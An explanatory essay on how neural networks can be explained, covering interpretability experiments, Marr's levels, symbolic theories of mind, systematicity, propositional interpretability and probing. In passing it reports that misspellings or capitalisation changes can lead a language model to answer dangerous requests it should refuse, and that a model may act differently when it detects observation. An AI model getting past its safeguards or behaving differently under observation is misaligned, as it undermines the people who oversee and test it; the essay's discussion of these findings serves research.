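# Symbolic, Phenomenological and Physical-Dynamics Explanations of Neural Networks

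## How neural networks work and what it means to explain them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Programmers don't choose the numbers used in that arithmetic; an automatic procedure adjusts them on examples until the outputs are good enough. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, and so do most systems that recognise speech or images. Engineers can read every number inside a network and still disagree about what would explain its behaviour. Some explain a network by what its internal states stand for, an approach that comes from the cognitive science of the 1950s. Others explain it by how its quantities change over time, much as a physicist explains a pendulum.

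Suppose someone types "The capital of France is" and a language model continues with "Paris". One possible explanation is that one internal state stood for France, another stood for the relation of being a capital, and the two together produced the name. We could also trace the states the network passed through, from its first layer to its last, and show that this path ends at "Paris". Or we could show how training adjusted the network's numbers through many small corrections until this prompt led to this word. All three explanations could be true, and the dispute is over whether any of them makes the others unnecessary.

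### Weights, activations and training

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) take a firm side in that dispute in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, but both sides accept their description of how a network works. A network consists of nodes arranged in layers, and each connection between nodes has a number called a weight. Each node multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. Training changes the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the network on new inputs is called inference. Activations are computed anew for each input.

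A network with one input x, one hidden node h, one output y and two weights is enough to show all of this:

h = max(0, w₁x)  and  y = w₂h

Suppose the network should return 3 when the input x is 2, and its weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. Then h = 1 and y = 1, which is too low. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Here it can be L = ½(y − 3)², which gives 2. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how steeply the loss changes as that weight increases. The slope is (y − 3)h = −2 for w₂ and (y − 3)w₂x = −4 for w₁. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent then subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, two updates bring the output to about 2.98.

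| Updates made | w₁ | w₂ | h | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.20 | 2.98 | 0.0003 |

If we now freeze the weights and feed in a new input, 1, the hidden activation is 1.10 and the output is 1.49. If we feed in −1, both are zero.

Any two positive weights whose product is 1.5, such as 0.5 and 3, would solve this toy task exactly. The network ended up near 1.10 and 1.35 because of where its weights started and how the update rule changed them. That explains the weights, but not what anything in the network means. The arithmetic is the same whether x is a temperature or a price, and if h stands for something, we cannot tell what from the equations alone.

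Real networks follow the same rule on a much larger scale. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write it as θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇L(θ⁽ᵗ⁾), where θ is the list of all the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the list of slopes. Together with the architecture, the data and a starting point, this equation completely describes training. They point out that nothing in the process is hidden. It is hard to understand because it is complex, with hundreds of billions of weights all affecting one another.

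A language model receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Paris", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.8 if the model gave it 0.022. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process the information at each position.

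### Why "Paris"?

The best-known evidence for explaining a model's answer by what its internal states stand for comes from a slightly harder question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". Inside the model they found features, patterns of activation that track a describable property, for Texas. When they suppressed those features and switched on the ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It would be hard to explain why the swap produced California's capital in particular if the Texas features played no part in the original answer. However, the model also seemed to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and the method gave satisfying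 insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

An account of this kind has to cover weights as well as activations, because the link from France to Paris must persist between prompts, and an activation that represents France exists only while the model is processing one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) locates such links mainly in the MLP layers, whose fixed weights connect some features to others.

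*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) uses activation patching to trace how an answer forms across a model's layers. This method copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. For example, if a state copied from a run on the language of France into a run on the capital of France changes the answer to "French", that state controls which relation the model applies. If a state copied from a run on the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", it controls the specific answer. Agarwal copied states at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer, in four models. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, relation swaps began to succeed more than 40% of the time at layer 6, and country swaps only at layer 18. The gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models. In early layers, copying the state at the country's own position changed the answer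 90–100% of the time, so the information about the country was already present there but had not yet reached the last token, where the model produces its next word.

There may be no single path to trace, though. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of layers that suffice to recall a fact, and finds several distinct sets for the same fact, often with gaps between the layers. Agarwal's account is also less of an alternative to the Texas experiment than it appears, because "relation" and "country" are labels for what the states carry. A strictly dynamical explanation would use only the equations and trajectories of the system's state, without such labels.

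*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tracked predictions across saved snapshots of Pythia, a public family of language models. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the models with 14 million and 70 million weights never ranked "Paris" first. The 160-million-weight model ranked it first at training step 32,000, but by step 143,000 "Paris" had fallen to third place, with a probability of 0.022. These models are tiny by present standards, and we shouldn't expect a current chatbot to lose this fact. But they show that a correct answer can rise and fall in a model's ranking during training, which "it learned the fact in training" leaves out.

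In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on invented biographies. It first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stalled for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data before it learned who was born where. The team suspected that during the stall the network was building the attention patterns that connect a name to the place where the model needs the fact. To test this, they restarted training from scratch with attention patterns taken from a network that had already passed the stall, and the stall disappeared. This is an explanation by training in a fairly strong sense, because the team not only recorded when facts appear but also found something that delays them and removed it.

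### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows and the representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical machinery. In Marr's example of a cash register, the computational level is addition, which is why the order of the shopping does not affect the bill. How the register adds is a question for the algorithmic level, and whether it uses gears or chips is a question for the implementation level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses sorting to illustrate that different machinery can do the same task, since Python code can sort on a laptop and a person can sort by hand with index cards.

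Each level can explain something by itself. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They explain the difference without looking inside the network. They say that training rewarded the model for predicting text, and 30 probably appears in text more often than 29.

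With neural networks there is a complication, because the levels can apply either to the finished network or to the process that made it.

| Level | The trained network answering "Paris" | The training process |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Predict the next token | Find weights with a low loss |
| Algorithmic | Perhaps: settle the relation, bring in the country, produce the capital | Gradient descent |
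| Implementation | Weights and nodes, running on chips | Choices of architecture, settings and software |

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, insist on separating how a network was trained from the procedure it then follows. We learn little about that procedure from knowing that gradient descent trained the network. They call it trivial to describe the procedure as just the arithmetic from input to output, since this leaves out what the numbers represent and what method the arithmetic carries out. The boundaries between levels are also disputed. Ku and colleagues place circuits, the connected components that together carry out a computation, under implementation, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat the search for circuits as a study of algorithms. The choice depends on whether one thinks of nodes and weights as the hardware or as the program.

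Two explanations that seem to conflict may describe a network at different levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) allows that a network's procedure may involve no symbols, meaning discrete internal tokens with fixed meanings, while a description in symbols remains useful at the computational level, because networks learn to approximate symbolic systems such as computer code and mathematics. Likewise, someone who explains "Paris" by the history of the weights doesn't contradict someone who explains it by a state that stands for France, unless one of them also claims that the other's explanation is false or unnecessary.

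### Three uses of "phenomenological"

Critics of explanation by representations often call their own approach phenomenological, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of lived experience. It goes back to Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and it describes how things appear to someone while setting aside the question of whether an external world exists. For example, when someone is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" usually comes to mind with no sense of having looked it up. Beckmann and colleagues start from observations like this one. They argue that much of our own thinking is opaque to us, so we should not be surprised that a network's operations are hard to split into explainable steps. From there they argue against attributing representations to networks at all.

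To physicists, by contrast, a phenomenological law relates measurable quantities and is accepted because it fits them, without being derived from underlying mechanisms. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were phenomenological until Newton derived them. The closest equivalent in deep learning is the neural scaling law, which describes how a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the computing power. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about a fifth. *Emergence* (2025) warns that such a relation can also be an artefact of curve fitting, and raises the question of how wide a range a power law must hold over to be meaningful. Physicists also call some models phenomenological. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) uses a chain of blocks joined by springs, with friction, as an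 analogy for a network, and reproduces the way successive layers separate different classes of data.

A law can lose this status when someone derives it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the preceding context grows. Their prediction had no adjustable parameters and closely matched the loss of models trained on two collections of text. Simon and colleagues still consider the general question open because no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents across realistic architectures and data.

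The word can also mean careful description of what a model does, seen from outside. *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026), a blog post that Claude wrote from its human author's observations, describes ChatGPT retelling a fairy tale about a princess who defeats a dragon by singing. The story hardly changed when the hero was a prince, but when the hero was called "XP-708-DQ", the kingdom became a galaxy and the dragon an alien threat. The post infers that a mechanism inside ChatGPT enforces consistency, but the observation is not enough to establish this. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes, results on a finite set of tests do not guarantee any particular mechanism behind them. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) borrows the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models,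 which describe and predict, and explanatory ones. The fairy-tale observation lets us predict that a robot's name will move the story into space, but it does not explain why.

The philosophical sense does not by itself imply the physicist's. Even if lived experience contains no inner symbols, nothing follows about whether a network's loss obeys a power law. A power law would hold just as well in a network full of representations. An argument from Husserl to the physics of learning needs further premises that need their own support.

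One question is whether neural networks contain representations, meaning internal states that carry information about something and that the network uses because they carry it. Another is whether dynamics, meaning the rule by which a network's state changes and the path it follows, can explain what people invoke representations to explain. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well represent Texas, but a sufficiently good account of its dynamics might still predict "Sacramento" without mentioning California. Those who favour dynamics also disagree with each other. Beckmann and colleagues want to do without representations, while Simon and colleagues hope for a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics and expect it to work alongside the search for a network's internal mechanisms.

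## Symbols, representations and the cognitivist account of the mind

In the 1950s most academic psychologists were behaviourists, who tried to explain what people do by stimulus and response, without appeal to inner states. As Davies and Khakzar recount, behaviourists could not explain how people learn language, form concepts or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and information processing. Cognitivism is a strong version of this approach, which holds that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of internal symbols that stand for things in the world. These symbols are discrete tokens with fixed meanings, and they can be reused and combined according to rules.

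### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The best-known statement of the view within computer science is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture (1976). They described a kind of machine they called a physical symbol system. It contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

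An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

Suppose a program stores the expressions CAPITAL(FRANCE, PARIS) and CAPITAL(JAPAN, TOKYO). Given the query CAPITAL(FRANCE, ?), it looks for a stored expression that begins the same way and prints the last token. The rule matches shapes, so it handles Japan just as well as France. It would also work if the programmer replaced FRANCE with G17 throughout. The token stands for France because of how the system uses it.

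Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Their standard for general intelligence was the range of things humans can do.

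Newell and Simon compared the physical symbol system hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and accepted that it could be false. Their evidence that symbols are sufficient for intelligence was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess. Their evidence that symbols are necessary came from psychology, where researchers had recorded people thinking aloud and written symbol-processing programs that modelled what they did. They also counted it in the hypothesis's favour that no rival theory was precise enough to build a working system from.

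Rosenbloom (2023) concedes in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* that neural networks handle many problems better than symbolic programs do, which casts doubt on the claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. The claim that they are sufficient survives in a weak form. A universal computer can run any algorithm, including a neural network, so symbols are enough in principle, but the achievements of purely symbolic programs are no longer good evidence that symbols are enough in practice.

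Rosenbloom's remedy is to define a symbol more loosely, as any indivisible element that is distinct from other elements, whether or not it stands for anything. Each node in a network then counts as a symbol with a number attached, and the success of networks supports a revised, "hybrid" hypothesis. But this makes the hypothesis much weaker. Designation was central to Newell and Simon's concept of a symbol, and on Rosenbloom's own analysis a single input node designates nothing. Rosenbloom deliberately leaves open whether networks have symbols in the traditional sense, which is the sense that matters for cognitivism.

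### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a thought is, whereas Newell and Simon had asked what intelligence requires. According to his computational theory of mind, to think that it is raining is to have a sentence-like representation with that meaning in one's head, and to reason is to transform such representations according to their form. He called this system of representations a language of thought.

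*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives the clearest comparison between connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, and the older, symbolic approach, which it calls "Classical". It defines a Classical theory by two commitments. The first is that mental representations have a combinatorial structure, so simple representations combine into complex ones whose meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to that structure. For example, a single rule can turn "P and Q" into P, whatever P and Q stand for.

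Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference between Classical and connectionist architectures with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The token for A is physically part of the token for "A and B". The connectionist machine has one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled A, with a connection between them, so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. It reaches the same conclusion, but the node for A is not part of the node for "A and B". The labels are only there for the reader, and erasing them would not change how the machine runs. To infer C from "C and D", the machine would need two more nodes and another connection.

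Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the parts of a mental sentence literally correspond to physical states of the brain, and that those states cause behaviour. However, they did not require the mind to contain explicitly written rules, and they agreed that a network of neurons could implement a Classical machine.

They also did not accuse connectionists of rejecting representations. Connectionists labelled their nodes with what they stood for, so both camps believed in inner states that encode the world. Even Paul Smolensky, who wanted to explain thinking at a "sub-symbolic" level, gave the smaller units at that level meanings of their own. The two sides disagreed about whether representations have parts that rules can operate on.

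### Three claims of different strength

When people argue about whether a neural network fits the cognitivist picture, they may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The symbol claim:** the network manipulates symbols.
- **The representation claim:** the network has representations, internal states that it uses for the information they carry, but these need not be symbols.
- **The description claim:** talk of representations is a useful way to summarise and predict what the network does, whatever is happening inside it.

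An ordinary program could control a machine that picks ripe tomatoes. For the seventh tomato, the machine's camera software writes COLOUR(T7, RED), and a rule turns any expression of the form COLOUR(x, RED) into PICK(x). RED is a symbol in this program. It is either present or absent, it has the same shape wherever it occurs, and the rule matches it by that shape.

Now suppose a neural network does the same job, and one of its layers has just two nodes. We can plot each activation a of this layer as a point on a plane, called the layer's activation space. Redness corresponds to the direction r = (0.8, 0.6) in this space. To find how far a extends in that direction, we multiply the matching coordinates of r and a and add the results, which gives r·a.

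| Tomato | Activations a | Redness r·a | Does the arm pick it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | (4.6, 2.2) | 5.0 | Yes |
| Half-ripe | (2.6, 0.7) | 2.5 | No |
| Green | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | No |

Later layers move the arm only when redness is above 3. If we subtract 5r from the activations for the ripe tomato, we get (0.6, −0.8), and the arm stays still. The activations carry information about redness, and the network uses that information to control what the arm picks, so the representation claim is true. But the symbol claim is false for this state, because nothing here behaves like the token RED. Redness comes in degrees, neither node alone stands for it, and no rule recognises it by its shape and inserts it into a larger expression.

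A third machine might use an enormous table that pairs every possible camera image with the instruction "pick" or "leave". Describing this machine as picking the red ones would still be useful. But the table's entries share no internal state for redness, so only the description claim is true.

Real networks have states much like the redness direction. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses one that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge activate it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. The first observation concerns information, or what causes a state, and the second concerns use, or what the state causes. These are the two main principles in philosophical theories of representation, and Chalmers notes that theories increasingly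 appeal to both. The direction doesn't match the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge perfectly, because other bridges can also activate it.

Symbols are one kind of representation, so a network can have representations without having symbols. An argument against symbols therefore does not by itself count against representations. Beckmann and colleagues reject both, so they need a separate argument against representations.

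### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for a language of thought starts from the observation that people's abilities to think different thoughts are connected. Their own example was about John and "the girl", but it is simpler to use John and Mary:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and our thoughts are connected in this way quite generally.
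2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. To think a thought is to have a mental representation of it.
4. If the two representations consist of the same parts in a different order, and each part keeps its meaning, then a mind that can form one can form the other.
5. If the representations have no parts, then having one gives no reason to expect the ability to have the other.
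6. Therefore, mental representations have parts, and there is a language of thought.
7. The representations in connectionist networks have no such parts. Therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network implements a language of thought.

In support of premise 1, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn any phrase in the book without learning the others, but a native English speaker who can say that John loves Mary can also say that Mary loves John. They expected animals' abilities to be connected in the same way. It would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

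An older argument for symbols relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody has ever understood an unlimited number, so connectionists could deny that people have this ability. Premise 1 is harder to deny because it is about things people plainly can do.

Premise 4 needs a further assumption. A programmer could write a symbolic system in which JOHN may appear only as the lover and MARY only as the loved one. Its representations would have parts, but it would not be systematic. To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that both names belong to the same grammatical category and can fill the same positions. This is reasonable for English speakers, but it means that symbols explain systematicity only when the rules are of the right kind, and a connectionist may ask why training could not give a network something equivalent.

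Premise 5 counts against networks only if systematicity has no other explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there did not seem to be one. A new explanation would therefore weaken the argument, but building a network that handles both sentences would not be enough. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it with a network that implements a language of thought, they have not offered an alternative to the language of thought.

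Fodor's language of thought hypothesis could be true even if the argument from systematicity fails. *Does Connectionism undermine Fodor's Language of Thought Hypothesis?* separates the hypothesis from three arguments Fodor gave for it, including the one from systematicity.

### What modern networks change

For a long time, experiments seemed to favour Fodor and Pylyshyn, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed on new combinations of familiar parts. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that this has changed. Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure found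 nowhere in the training data.

They attribute the improvement partly to scale and partly to meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems instead of one large one. In each problem, the network might learn a few invented words and then be tested on a new combination of them. Over many such problems, it gets better at combining what it has just learned. Networks trained this way also match people's mistakes better than purely symbolic models do, since people often rely on rough heuristics where a symbolic system would follow the rule exactly.

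If networks can do these things, people's ability to do them is no longer good evidence that people think in symbols. In terms of Marr's levels, Griffiths and colleagues challenge symbols as an account of the mind's algorithm, but not as a description of the problem it solves. They also point out that the networks showed these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, including human language.

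They acknowledge gaps remain. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it should refuse. Language models also train on trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Networks trained on that smaller amount have a much less impressive command of language.

The reply does not fully escape McLaughlin's dilemma. A large network might handle "Mary loves John" because training has built something like a symbol system inside it, and Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility. They expect large networks to fall somewhere between those that simply implement symbols and those that have nothing resembling them. Researchers will have to examine the internal mechanisms to find out, because both kinds of network could produce the same sentences.

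Inferences from networks to people face a similar problem. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy" of concluding from a system's human-like behaviour that it works by human-like mechanisms. Their main target is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments and presented as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. On one standard decision task, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models predicted human choices about as well as Centaur, given only a description of the task and no special training on it. A good match to human choices is therefore weak evidence that a model chooses in the way people do.

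This warning affects Griffiths and colleagues' further claim that networks provide "an increasingly complete account" of how human minds approximate symbolic systems. That claim is about mechanisms in people, and similar behaviour is not enough to support it. The warning does not affect their main point, that systematic behaviour does not prove the presence of symbols.

### Attributing beliefs and goals to AI systems

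Even if a network has representations, we might still want to know what it believes and what it is trying to do. Chalmers calls the attempt to find this out "propositional interpretability". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 25%.

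Most current interpretability methods are designed to find concepts, but Chalmers argues that identifying the active concepts is not enough to tell what a system is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake happening might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

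Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would read a network's weights and activations and list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The network's standing beliefs would be stored in its weights, and its current judgements would be in its activations.

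No existing method comes close to this. Chalmers describes a promising step in which researchers trained one detector to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to identify which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the detectors could recover a whole proposition, such as "Greg lives in Italy." But this approach worked only in small artificial settings, and researchers have done much less work on detecting goals than on detecting beliefs.

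This programme depends on the representation claim but not on the symbol claim. Chalmers states that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. The attitudes need not be mental in any rich sense either. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation of everything a network does may be possible in principle and will often predict better. But people may be unable to follow it, and it would not give the system's reasons for acting. It could also miss what different cases have in common. For example, two chess programs with different algorithms might both give up a knight because they are trying to save the queen.

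Another objection is that researchers are looking for beliefs and goals in the wrong place. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe the usual method as finding a candidate internal state and checking it against a list of what a belief should do. According to one proposed list, beliefs should be mostly accurate, fit together, occur across different topics and guide what the system does.

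States other than belief can pass the same tests. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, a state philosophers call acceptance. It guides action, can occur in many subjects, and has to be fairly consistent with the lawyer's other assumptions. We can distinguish the two by watching what happens as circumstances change, because a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while an acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from a network's activations. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too crude to tell belief from acceptance.

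Friedman and Duede find the same difficulty with intentions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, it can select "hat" as the final word while "cat" continues to influence the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model was not committed to "hat" the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often make plans with a backup. Both readings fit the same internal evidence, so that evidence cannot show which is right.

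They propose studying what models do across many situations, varying the prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then watched whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Researchers could observe these shifts without deciding whether the models have beliefs, and the findings are useful to anyone who deploys such models.

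The objection does not affect the claim about representation, because a state that a model merely accepts still represents something. Behavioural evidence alone also has limits. Da Pelo and colleagues showed that a match in behaviour can reveal little about mechanisms. Friedman and Duede recognise that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed. They also agree that internal methods are worth pursuing, and object only to treating them as most of the answer.

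Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a probe finds a state in a coding model that seems to represent "this program is safe to run". The researchers could keep the evidence about the program fixed and increase the harm a mistake would do, for instance by telling the model that the program will control hospital equipment instead of a test machine. If the state disappears, it looks more like acceptance than belief. If the state remains but the model now refuses to run the program, the model may still believe the program is safe but require more certainty before taking a larger risk.

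## The evidence for representations inside neural networks

Beliefs and acceptances are both representations, so we should ask whether a network has representations before asking which of the two it has. Machine-learning researchers seldom ask this, because they call almost any internal state between input and output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this usage makes it trivially true that networks have representations, and sets a stricter standard.

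### When a state counts as a representation

Yetman proposes that an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if four conditions hold: (1) R carries information about z; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to z, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour; and (4) R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

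Information here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R), where H(z) is our uncertainty about z and H(z|R) is the uncertainty that remains when we know R. Suppose half the texts given to a translation network are French and half are English, so our uncertainty about a text's language is 1 bit. If one node is active for 90% of the French texts and 10% of the English ones, knowing whether it is active reduces our uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The node therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the language.

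This condition is very weak by itself, because almost everything carries a little information about almost everything else. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. But a driver uses the map to find streets, not to learn about ink, so it represents only the streets. Someone who used the map only to soak up spilled milk would not be using its information about streets.

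Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Harding (2023), whose account is otherwise close to Yetman's, explicitly requires this because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman rejects this requirement. Success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and one whose map is right only about the highways will still find their way on the highways.

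The two accounts will rarely conflict when applied to an actual network. A state that merely correlates with a feature can fail to match it on a particular occasion. In the most convincing experiments, researchers deliberately create such a mismatch and check whether the network then behaves as if the state were correct.

### The argument against look-up tables

Some critics of language models think they produce their answers from memory, with no need for representations. In its pure form, this is the view that a model is a look-up table, which pairs stored inputs with outputs and retrieves an answer instead of working one out. Yetman argues against it by elimination:

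1. A system that works only by look-up cannot handle inputs unlike those it has stored. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain 13 × 12.
2. Some language models handle inputs unlike any they met in training.
3. So these models do not work only by look-up, at least on those inputs.
4. Processing based on representations would explain their success, and there is no other serious candidate.
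5. Therefore, representations drive some of these models' behaviour.

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet up to 99.99% of the model's moves were legal. The researchers then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time, even though many of the positions could not have occurred in its training data.

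Yetman's other example is about colour. Researchers gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the researchers had scrambled the pairs at random. They also rotated the whole colour space, so that every pair was new but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on this version, although a model that had memorised the usual pairs should have done badly. The scores are modest, though the test counted "wine" as wrong when the expected answer was "dark red".

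One reply is that a model might retrieve answers approximately. A translation table could sort words into buckets by the letter pairs they contain, and so translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" the same way as "kitten". Yetman answers that such buckets are themselves learned representations of the input. This is fair, but it makes the conclusion less interesting, since these buckets represent spelling rather than cats. Yetman responds similarly to the comparison of a language model to a compressed, blurry copy of the Web, arguing that compression is one way a system could form representations.

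Premise 4 is the weakest. Yetman mentions that some organisms control their behaviour through continuous feedback, without any internal stand-in for what they are dealing with, but does not show that language models cannot work in a similar way. The argument therefore rules out pure memorisation but does not answer those who reject representations because they favour dynamical explanation.

Yetman also doesn't think behaviour can settle the matter. For example, Maha might be driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she might arrive with them an hour later. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If roadworks had blocked her way, she would have failed even with a perfect map. We would have to know what happened inside the car to tell these cases apart.

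### Probing and intervention

Researchers look inside a network in two main ways. They use probing to read a property from its activations, and intervention to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

To test whether a layer of the translation network carries information about a text's language, researchers run many French and English texts through the network and record that layer's activations. They train a probe to predict the language from those activations alone, keeping the network's own weights fixed. If the probe predicts the language of new texts well, the layer carries that information.

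Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Any later layer can also compute a weighted sum, so if a linear probe succeeds, the information is at least available to the network. A more powerful probe might extract something that the network could never recover. A linear probe's failure is much less informative than its success, because the information might be present in a more complicated form.

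Probes can also pick up the wrong property. Yetman describes a study in which probes trained on the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, separated true statements from false ones with 72% to 97% accuracy. When the researchers tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. The probes had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

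Even a perfect probe would not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Take the one-node network from the beginning, y = w₂h, and add a second hidden node g whose outgoing weight is zero:

y = w₂h + 0·g

If node g equals the temperature outside, a probe can read the temperature from it perfectly. But changing g has no effect on y, while changing node h does. Only intervening on the nodes reveals this difference.

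For the state to count as a representation, the change in output must also fit what the state is supposed to stand for. If researchers damage a state that encodes parts of speech and the model starts confusing dogs with horses, they have shown that the state affects the output, but not that the model uses it to represent parts of speech. In the best interventions, researchers therefore replace one content with another and predict the new output. They often do this by adding a vector to the activations, so that the activations point in the direction for one feature instead of another.

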